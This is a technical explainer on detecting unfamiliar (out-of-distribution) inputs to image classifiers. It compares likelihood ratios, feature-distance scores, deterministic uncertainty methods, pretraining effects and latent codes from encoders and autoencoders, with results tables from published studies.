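Suppose the main model assigns an image of a shirt a log-likelihood of −1,000, made up of −300 for the background and −700 for the shirt itself, and the background model assigns −300 and −900 to the same parts. The score is the difference between the two totals, so the background terms cancel and the shirt scores 200. An image of a digit might get −150 for the background and −450 for the digit from both models. Its score would then be 0, even though its total of −600 under the main model is higher than the shirt's.

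The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.089 to 0.994, and for detecting SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data from 0.095 to 0.930. Ren and colleagues also tested the method on DNA from bacteria discovered after the training data had been collected. There the likelihood depended heavily on the share of two of the four DNA bases. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers.

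Serrà and colleagues obtained a likelihood ratio without training a second model. They subtracted an image's compressed size from its negative log₂-likelihood, both in bits per dimension, so the compressor serves as a general-purpose background model. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
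|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well for simple images but helps much less with photographs of other objects. Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 also overstates how well it detects unfamiliar images, because the same score partly separates CIFAR-10's own test images from its training images, where the ideal result is 0.5.

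With a ratio, the difficult choice becomes which comparison, or background, distribution to use. If that distribution were narrower than the data in the normal example, the ratio would be highest for the most extreme values. Le Lan and Dinh describe the background distribution as an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. Ren and colleagues tuned theirs on other unfamiliar datasets. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the need to identify and model the background as the method's main limitation.

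### Better generative models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce much better pictures than the models of 2018 but haven't solved the problem. Ding and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 pixels and found that it also gave SVHN images a higher likelihood. Li and colleagues report that a diffusion transformer can fail catastrophically at detecting unfamiliar images. They also report that, among flows of different sizes trained on faces, the better generative models weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Changing the score may help more than improving the model. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from applying the typicality test to single images, with SVHN among the unfamiliar datasets.

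When Ding and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN mostly received lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10. They then used ImageNet as the familiar data and compared several encoders trained without labels. Two of them, MAE and DINO, have the same architecture, number of features and training images. The AUROC averaged 0.638 with MAE's features and 0.872 with DINO's across four unfamiliar datasets. On one of the four, a set of nature photographs, density in MAE's features did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.414.

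MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, pixel by pixel, while DINO learns to give similar features to different crops of the same photograph. MAE's task resembles the one that coupling layers solve using local colour, which may partly explain its poor result. The density model seems to matter less, since replacing it with the distance to nearby training images in the same features gave 0.666 for MAE and 0.873 for DINO.

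## Do learned features reveal unfamiliar inputs better?

A detector can reuse the features that a classifier already computes for each image. It compares the features of a new image with those of the training images and flags the prediction as unreliable when they are far apart. How well this works depends partly on how the detector measures distance, but more on what information the features contain.

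### Distance to the class means

Confidence also comes from the features, but softmax discards part of what they contain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the features f of each class c follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. Up to a constant, the log-density of class c is then

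−½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f

The first two terms on the right are a linear function of the features, like a logit in a network's final layer. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax. But without that term, nothing shows whether the features are far from every class.

Take a single feature with variance 1 and two equally common classes with means −2 and 2. The logit gap is 4f, and the two scores behave very differently:

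| Feature | Confidence | Squared distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0 |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 64 |

To apply this to a trained network, Lee and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class to get μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
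3. For a new image, compute (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c), the squared Mahalanobis distance, for every class.
4. Use the smallest of these distances as the uncertainty score.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives a shift less weight in directions where the familiar features vary more. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a shift of 3 in the first adds 3²/4 = 2.25 to the squared distance, while a shift of 2 in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

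They also refined the method in two ways. The first refinement changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then measures the distance again. In their experiments, this separated familiar from unfamiliar images better. The second computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. The table gives results for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The last column gives the share of SVHN images accepted at a cut-off that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

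| Score | AUROC | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| With pixel changes | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| With both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the refinements. A logistic regression sets the layer weights, and it needs examples of both normal and abnormal inputs, so the comparison with plain confidence isn't quite fair. But Lee and colleagues report that their method keeps its performance when they tune it using only the training data.

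### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Real features may not be Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard statistical test on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption. Their own score compares the new image with individual training images:

1. Divide every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction matters.
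2. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new image's vector to that of each training image.
3. Sort the distances and use the k-th smallest as the uncertainty score.
4. Set the cut-off so that, for example, 95% of familiar images pass.

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so one odd training image can't make the area around it look familiar.

Dividing feature vectors by their length discards useful information, because the vectors tend to be shorter for new classes. Still, direction alone can help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In the earlier example of drift towards a constant prediction, the familiar features (6, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the unfamiliar ones (1, 1, 5, 3, 1) have the same length. After the division they are 1.27 apart, close to the maximum of 1.41 for vectors of length 1 without negative entries.

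The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that a CIFAR-10 network accepted when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of familiar images. The last column is for a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which makes the features of images from the same class more similar.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours, contrastive training |
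|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 59.7 | 9.2 | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 54.6 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Textures | 66.5 | 23.2 | 26.7 | 8.1 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 45.2 | 67.7 | 18.5 | 1.8 |
| Places365 | 62.5 | 83.5 | 47.8 | 23.0 |
| Average | 57.7 | 37.9 | 29.2 | 11.1 |

Mahalanobis distance did better than the nearest-neighbour score on three of the five datasets, but worse than plain confidence on the other two. The nearest-neighbour score was better on average because it never did that badly. Changing how the network was trained had a larger effect than changing the score. Contrastive training cut the average for nearest neighbours by 18 points, whereas replacing Mahalanobis distance with nearest neighbours cut the average by 9 points.

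Near OOD images remained hard. Even with contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 38.8% of CIFAR-100 images.

### Density for missing knowledge, entropy for ambiguity

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, an earlier version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, used features to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without an ensemble. Their method, DDU, has these steps:

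1. Train one classifier with cross-entropy, using an architecture that limits how far features can move when the input moves.
2. Run the training images through it once, and compute a mean μ_c and a separate covariance matrix Σ_c for each class.
3. For a new image, compute the density of its features, q(f) = Σ_c π_c N(f; μ_c, Σ_c), where π_c is the share of training images in class c and N is the Gaussian density.
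4. If the density is low, report high epistemic uncertainty and ignore the softmax output.
5. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax output as the aleatoric uncertainty.

Neither density nor softmax entropy is enough alone. An ambiguous digit has a high density if the training set contains many like it, and the softmax entropy of a shoe can take almost any value. The Gaussians can also be used to compute class probabilities, but these were poorly calibrated on CIFAR-10, with a calibration error of 0.039 for an ordinary network, compared with 0.007 for softmax.

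For a network trained on Dirty-MNIST, DDU's density separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.844 for entropy. Entropy separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.897. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DDU used one network and reached AUROCs of 0.979 on house numbers and 0.918 on CIFAR-100. The mutual information of a five-network ensemble reached 0.976 and 0.914.

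Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks through Statistical Inference on Latent Space*, reported a much larger advantage over ensembles. They fitted Gaussians at every hidden layer of small MNIST networks, leaving one digit out of training each time. With one setting, their method accepted 93% of correct predictions and rejected 76% of images of the missing digit. Ensembles of ten accepted at least 95% of correct predictions but rejected at most 53% of images of the missing digit. However, the ensemble score only counted votes, and the threshold already required all ten members to agree. Averaging the members' probabilities would have allowed a stricter threshold.

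### Feature collapse

None of these scores can distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if both have the same features. Training a network to predict labels makes this likely, because the loss rewards separating the classes but not keeping any other information. Researchers use the term "feature collapse" for clearly different inputs ending up with nearly the same features.

Li and colleagues trained a network on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5. Fur is probably enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have fur too. To detect the dogs, the network would have needed features that distinguish them from cats, which were useless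 for its training task.

Mukhoti and colleagues saw a milder version in LeNet, an older and simpler convolutional network. LeNet's feature density had an AUROC of 0.813 on the same Dirty-MNIST test where DDU reached 0.998.

### Keeping different inputs apart

One remedy is to limit how little and how much the features can move when the input moves. For any two inputs x and x′, the network should satisfy

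K₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K₂‖x − x′‖

where K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, since different inputs must have different features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in a familiar image from moving its features far away.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods built on this idea. DUQ (2020) adds a training penalty on the gradient with respect to the input. Like an RBF network, it bases its output on distances, but measures them from the features to one centre per class. SNGP (2020) uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. It also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model that becomes more uncertain as features move away from the training data. In Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, DUQ had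 an AUROC of 0.937 on house numbers and SNGP had 0.940, only slightly better than the 0.930 of ordinary softmax entropy.

DDU also uses spectral normalisation, which by itself gives only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output g(x). If g(x) changes by at most s times as much as x, the sum x + g(x) changes by between 1 − s and 1 + s times as much as x. With s = 0.5, ten such layers give a lower bound of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and an upper bound of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

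These bounds are very loose, and there is no lower bound if s is 1 or more. Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a limit of 3 on each layer's stretching for their Dirty-MNIST network. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that this network avoids feature collapse, even though it worked very well in the test.

A positive lower bound also can't hold everywhere in pixel space. The CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues turned 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, and any continuous map to fewer dimensions sends some different inputs to the same point. At best, the bound can hold on a smaller set, such as realistic photographs.

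Even if the bound held, it would preserve distances in pixel space. In the earlier wallpaper example, changing the digit moved the picture by about 6, while shifting the whole picture by one pixel moved it by about 32. If a network satisfies the bounds with K₁ = 0.5 and K₂ = 2, changing the digit moves its features by at most 13, and shifting the picture moves them by at least 16. The network would therefore treat the shifted copy as more unusual than a different digit.

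Mukhoti and colleagues also tested how much each part of their design contributes. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (no residual connections) | Softmax entropy | 0.869 | 0.817 |
| VGG-16 | Feature density | 0.886 | 0.867 |
| Wide ResNet | Softmax entropy | 0.930 | 0.881 |
| Wide ResNet | Feature density | 0.973 | 0.915 |
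| Wide ResNet, spectral normalisation | Softmax entropy | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| Wide ResNet, spectral normalisation | Feature density (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.918 |

Spectral normalisation improved feature density by only 0.006 and 0.003. The gap between VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet is much larger. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections may explain this gap, but the networks differ in other ways, and VGG-16 was also less accurate on CIFAR-10.

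Postels and colleagues varied the strength of these constraints in small MNIST networks, then tested how well the uncertainty scores identified errors on rotated digits. For DUQ, a stronger penalty correlated with worse error detection (−0.83). Only MIR clearly improved with more regularisation. It attaches a decoder to the network and trains the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the image, rather than constraining distances. Postels and colleagues suspect that relying on pixel distance hurts the other methods.

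Learning to reconstruct images may not be enough either. MAE also learns this way, and Ding and colleagues found its features much worse than DINO's for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Do feature scores track errors?

A useful uncertainty score should also rise when a classifier starts making mistakes on familiar objects under new conditions. Postels and colleagues tested this by corrupting CIFAR images in 15 ways, each at five strengths. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using a driving simulator in which the sun set and the rain got heavier. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing wrong predictions from correct ones.

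| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| DDU (density only) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU's density scored worst in every column, and in the driving simulator it was worse than guessing. DUQ has no result in two columns because its training failed on those tasks. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only feature-based method that consistently beat softmax entropy, though the two were practically tied in the simulator. Unlike the other feature-based methods, SNGP derives its uncertainty from its class predictions.

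The test is somewhat unfair to DDU, which is meant to use softmax entropy when density is high. Many mistakes occur on images that resemble two familiar classes, and such images can have ordinary features. But the results show that feature density can't replace confidence for detecting ordinary mistakes, however well it detects house numbers.

### What pretraining adds

A network trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks need not learn the features that distinguish a dog, but one that has already trained on thousands of other classes may have learned them. In 2021 Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported that such pretraining greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, they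 raised the AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.96.

Those classes include cats, dogs and trucks, so the network had already been trained on the subjects of the CIFAR-10 images, though the images were new to the final classifier. Li and colleagues found evidence that this earlier training matters. They tested 54 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K photographs whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's usual thousand. Among the most accurate models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC, even though their ImageNet accuracy was barely different.

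An encoder's pretraining data may include the classes that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar. This overlap helps someone who wants a classifier of 100 classes to reject photographs of dogs, because the encoder has already seen dogs. But it makes the benchmark result weak evidence of how the same system would handle something absent from the pretraining data, such as a newly designed machine or a rare disease. Overlap is also much harder to check for when a model has trained on images from across the web.

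Li and colleagues included two encoders trained at that scale: CLIP, which matches images with text, and DINOv2, a successor to DINO. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that ImageNet classifiers accepted when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, confidence | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, confidence | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
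| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| CLIP, large | 68.6 | 68.5 | 54.3 | 44.1 |
| DINOv2, giant | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

DINOv2 did much better than the ordinary ResNet-50, but even with its better score it failed to flag about a third of the textures and nearly half of the new object classes. The networks also differ in size and architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement.

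### Which score suits which network?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared more than 20 scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs, using VGG-13 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with its usual classes and, separately, with broader ones), and TinyImageNet (200 classes).

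They used CLIP's features to sort the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups. For CIFAR-10, house numbers fell in the middle group and textures and scenery were farther away, whereas the usual benchmark counts all three as far. When they tested for unfamiliar images, they left out familiar images that the network had misclassified, so that flagging ordinary mistakes wouldn't affect a score's results. They then ranked the scores within each test and looked for groups of scores whose ranks did not differ significantly from the best.

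For ordinary mistakes, scores based on softmax probabilities were best on both networks. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network:

| | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Vision transformer, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Scores based on the logits, and a nearest-neighbour score | Gradient size, and reconstruction error of the features |
| Middle and far | Nearest neighbours, distance to the decision boundary, and similarity to a typical example of a class | The same two scores |

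The gradient score, GradNorm, measures how much the final layer's weights would change if one trained the network towards a uniform prediction. The reconstruction score uses kernel principal component analysis to measure how poorly the main patterns in the training features reproduce a new image's features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class bunch tightly around their mean and the class means spread out evenly. Neural collapse concerns familiar images, unlike feature collapse. VGG-13 came close to this state on TinyImageNet, which makes similarity to a class mean a good test of whether an image is familiar. The transformer's features stayed more spread out within each class, so the class means described them less well.

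They conclude that how the features are structured matters more than how sophisticated the score is. Sun and colleagues' gain from contrastive training also supports this. But the two networks differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which of these changes the ranking.

The study also tested whether Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 random passes per image, improves the scores. The measure is the share of inputs that the system accepts but gets wrong, averaged over all cut-offs. Lower is better, and the values appear to be multiplied by 1,000.

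| Familiar data | Tested on | Best without dropout passes | Best with dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 163.5 | 163.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 287.3 | 287.8 |
| TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet test images | 97.1 | 91.4 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 220.0 | 215.7 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 344.5 | 340.2 |

Dropout helped in all nine tests with TinyImageNet but in only one of nine with CIFAR-10. The differences are small, partly because even a perfect ranking can't reach zero when some inputs have no correct label. If a share u of the inputs is unfamiliar, the lowest possible value is u²/2, which is 125 on this scale when u is one half. The high values for SVHN may mostly reflect its large number of images, which raises this minimum.

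### Far features and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and networks won't solve the underlying problem. A feature score measures whether an image's features are unusual, but neither unusual features nor uncertainty about the label is the same as coming from a different distribution.

To find out how much of the error comes from overlapping features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of both ImageNet images and unfamiliar ones, then tested it on new images from the same sources. This gave the classifier information that no real system would have, but it still couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on hard datasets. With features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A detector with a curved boundary might do better, so Li and colleagues' claim that this error is irreducible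 for any method using the features is too strong.

Irrelevant features also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with variance 1, and an unfamiliar image differs in only one of them, by five standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar image averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The unusual feature adds about 24, which is less than one standard deviation, so the image is hard to distinguish from a familiar one. With only 32 features, the standard deviation would be 8, and the same increase would be three standard deviations, making the image easier to detect.

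Li and colleagues found this effect in real networks. When they used the unfamiliar images to help choose a smaller set of feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

The best distance measure also varies. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance worked better than Euclidean distance for a CIFAR-10 network. Li and colleagues used an ImageNet network and gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. As they did so, the Gaussians fitted the features of familiar inputs less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

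Confidence can also fail to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network can reasonably have low confidence in any one label. Confidence distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Confidence was also as high on striped textures, which are unfamiliar, as on familiar images.

Despite this argument, an AUROC of 0.98 on house numbers is a good result, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes. But the argument does mean that success on one kind of unfamiliar image is weak evidence of success on another, because someone has to decide which differences make an image unfamiliar. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a density model that tracks breeds gives each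 dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so it treats ordinary dogs as unfamiliar. Recording only whether an animal is a dog or a cat would work better for detecting other animals, but detecting new breeds would require information about breed.

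## What changes when classifiers are trained on latent codes instead of pixels?

In many systems, designers reuse one encoder for several tasks. They freeze its weights and train only a small classifier, the head, on its codes. An ensemble of heads takes little compute because the encoder runs once per image and only the heads are duplicated. But the heads all receive the same code, so information the encoder discarded can't make their predictions differ, as it could with separate networks trained on pixels.

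### A coordinate that never varies in training

Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the second is 0 in every training example. Two linear classifiers trained on these inputs both learn a weight of 3 for the first coordinate. For the second they keep their random starting weights, say 0.4 and −0.3, because no training example changes them. For the test input (1, 50), the logit of class A minus the logit of class B is

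3 × 1 + 0.4 × 50 = 23 for one member

3 × 1 − 0.3 × 50 = −12 for the other

One member is certain of A and the other is certain of B, so their average is close to 50% and their mutual information is almost 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

If a frozen encoder in front of the heads keeps only the first coordinate, the code is 1, and both heads compute a gap of 3 and report 95% for A. They would give the same answer for the familiar input (1, 0).

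Whether 95% is a good answer depends on what the second coordinate measures. Take a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. If the coordinate is the brightness of a label that a new scanner prints in the corner, it has no bearing on the diagnosis, so the heads are right to ignore it and the pixel ensemble raises a false alarm. If the coordinate measures a shadow caused by a disease absent from the training data, the alarm is justified and the heads are overconfident. The training data are identical in both cases and can't be used to tell them apart, so whoever chooses the encoder has to judge in advance which one applies.

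A trained encoder might not drop the second coordinate completely. It starts from random weights too, so if the coordinate never varied in its own training, it might compute x₁ + 0.2x₂. Its codes for the training inputs would be the same as before, but the code for (1, 50) would be 11.

| Ensemble | Probabilities of A at (1, 0) | Probabilities of A at (1, 50) | Mutual information at (1, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
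| Two classifiers on both coordinates | 95%, 95% | above 99.99%, below 0.01% | 1.00 |
| Two heads on x₁ | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 0 |
| Two heads on x₁ + 0.2x₂ | 95%, 95% | both above 99.99% | 0 |

The last row is the worst outcome, because the encoder's accidental response to the new coordinate makes both heads predict the same class with very high confidence. If each head had its own encoder, another encoder might compute x₁ − 0.15x₂, giving a code of −6.5 and a gap of −19.5, so the heads would disagree again.

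### Different images with the same code

If an encoder f gives the same code to an image x that resembles the training data and an image x′ that doesn't, a problem called feature collapse, then h(f(x)) = h(f(x′)) for every classifier head h. Confidence, entropy, mutual information and any other score computed from the heads' predictions are therefore equal for the two images. Adding more heads, or more varied ones, doesn't help. If the heads' predictions differ at that code, both images are flagged. Distance scores computed from the codes can't separate the images either, because they also depend only on the code.

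To tell such images apart, a detector needs information from outside the code. For example, it can decode the code back into an image and compare the result with the original. In the two-coordinate example, a decoder trained on the same data would turn the code 1 into (1, 0), which is 50 away from the original input.

Reconstruction error fails to identify unfamiliar images when the autoencoder (an encoder trained together with a decoder) copies them too well. *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports that autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 closely reproduced SVHN house numbers. Variation between reconstructions made with different weight settings didn't identify the house numbers as unfamiliar either, and adding sparsity and regularisation didn't solve the problem. An encoder can therefore discard the information needed to detect an unfamiliar image, or keep so much that reconstruction error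 doesn't indicate whether an image is familiar.

### Ambiguity that the encoder adds

Let X be an image, Z = f(X) its code and Y its label. H(Y|X) is the entropy of the label that remains, on average, once we know the image. Because Z is computed from X, knowing both is the same as knowing X alone, so

H(Y|X) = H(Y|X, Z) ≤ H(Y|Z)

The inequality holds because extra information can't raise entropy on average. Encoding an image therefore leaves the label's average uncertainty unchanged or increases it.

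Suppose every image of a 1 or a 7 is perfectly clear, the two digits are equally common, and an encoder discards the bar at the top of the 7, so all these images get the same code. The label's entropy is 0 given the pixels but 1 bit given the code. Well-trained heads will all predict 50/50, so their disagreement, as measured by mutual information, is zero. More labelled codes would only confirm the even split, so this uncertainty counts as aleatoric for the heads, even though access to the pixels would remove it completely.

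The rule applies to the average, and entropy can change in the opposite direction for a single image. Suppose ten equally common images share a code. Nine are clear 1s, and the tenth is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. The code's label is then a 1 with probability 95%, which is 0.29 bits of entropy. Entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.29 for the ambiguous image and rises from 0 to 0.29 for each clear one, so the average rises from 0.10 to 0.29. A head ensemble can therefore understate the ambiguity of an image that a person should check.

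The inequality also describes the best possible predictions, not those of trained networks. With few labelled examples, a classifier head trained on a good code may well beat a network trained from scratch on pixels. But decoding the code first cannot recover the information lost in encoding. *Dueling Decoders* (2019) applied this rule to variational autoencoders. On average, classifying the decoded images preserved 88% of the label information that a small neural network could extract directly from the codes.

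### Codes that can grow without bound

A ReLU head takes the code as its input, so by the theorem of Hein and colleagues its confidence tends to 1 as the code moves outward along almost any ray. Encoding prevents this only if it keeps the codes from moving far. If the encoder is also a ReLU network with a linear output layer, the encoder and head form one larger ReLU network, and the theorem applies to pixel inputs as before.

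Some encoders bound their codes, for example by scaling each one to length 1. Confidence then has a limit below 1, as it does with a final normalisation layer, but that limit can be very close to 1.

### What different encoders keep

A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each image a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension, draws a code from that distribution, and decodes it. Its training loss is

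reconstruction error + β · KL divergence from the prior

The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, and β sets the weight of the second term. For one dimension the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the dimension carries no information about the image. A precise encoding, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, has a divergence of 3.8. With β = 1, using the dimension this way reduces the total loss only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than 3.8. Details that affect few pixels are therefore the most likely to be lost, whether or not the label depends on them. The penalty also pulls the codes of training images towards the origin, but it is never computed for unfamiliar images during training, so it doesn't bound their codes.

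The encoder's σ can be an unreliable warning signal. An image with almost no contrast carries little information, so its σ should rise towards the prior's value. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, varied the contrast of natural image patches and found that the means behaved as expected but the variances did not. They found similar inconsistencies for corrupted and unfamiliar images. To fix this, they added a latent variable that multiplies the decoder's output, so that it can account for overall contrast and leave the other variables to describe content. A small value of this variable pushes the rest of the code back to the prior, which signals maximal uncertainty, although a classifier head that reads only the means would still miss that signal.

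A diffusion autoencoder represents an image with two codes. An encoder produces a compact semantic code, and a second code, the noise from which a diffusion model rebuilds the image, holds the remaining small details (*Global Counterfactual Directions*, 2024). *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) shows that, for faces, changing the noise while keeping the semantic code fixed altered only minor details such as the pattern of the hair.

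Linear classifiers trained on the semantic code recognised 40 attributes of celebrity faces with an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for codes from StyleGAN, another image generator. The semantic code is therefore a good input for classifiers that predict such attributes. It might be a poor input for tasks that depend on fine texture, as classifying tissue scans may.

Self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled images, and what information they keep depends on the training task. DINO is trained to produce matching codes for different crops of the same image, which favours discarding whatever differs between the crops. If training also changed the colours of the crops, the codes would tend to lose colour as well. Losing colour would not hurt a classifier that recognises dogs, but it would hurt one that judges whether fruit is ripe. Ding and colleagues found a large difference between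 DINO and MAE in detecting unfamiliar images, which suggests that the choice of training task matters at least as much as the choice of classifier head.

### Where unfamiliar images land

VAE training pulls the codes towards the prior but doesn't spread them evenly over it. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) found large pockets of the prior that the training codes left uncovered. Researchers call such regions holes. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) defines a hole either as a region with high prior density but few training codes, or as a place where neighbouring codes decode to very different images. It cites earlier evidence that the two definitions are connected.

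The same paper demonstrates this with a VAE trained only on 0s and 1s, whose codes were confined to the surface of a sphere so that none could drift off to infinity. When the encoder received 9s, it mapped them densely into the hole. *Towards Robust Deep Learning* (Glazunov, 2025) reports more generally that unfamiliar inputs and adversarial images mostly land in holes. That thesis also includes toy experiments on a sphere, so the two results are probably not independent.

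Confining the codes to a closed surface helps explain the result. If the codes of familiar images fill most of that surface, the only free space is in the gaps between them. But the encoder won't necessarily map an unfamiliar image to a gap, and could equally well map an unfamiliar 9 to the region occupied by familiar 0s.

*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) found that codes taken from holes, the empty regions of the latent space, still carried some information from the training text. A decoder may also turn almost anything into something familiar. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022), autoencoders with few latent dimensions produced reconstructions that all looked like MNIST characters. At 12 dimensions, they all looked like one generic character that was not from MNIST.

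Distance in code space doesn't always match a person's idea of unfamiliarity. Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an autoencoder on simulated fluid swirling behind a cylinder, then encoded random noise and a simple real flow between two plates. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training codes, was more uncertain about the real flow than about the noise, even after they tuned it to separate the unfamiliar datasets as clearly as possible. Because of that tuning, its success at flagging those datasets didn't come from a blind test.

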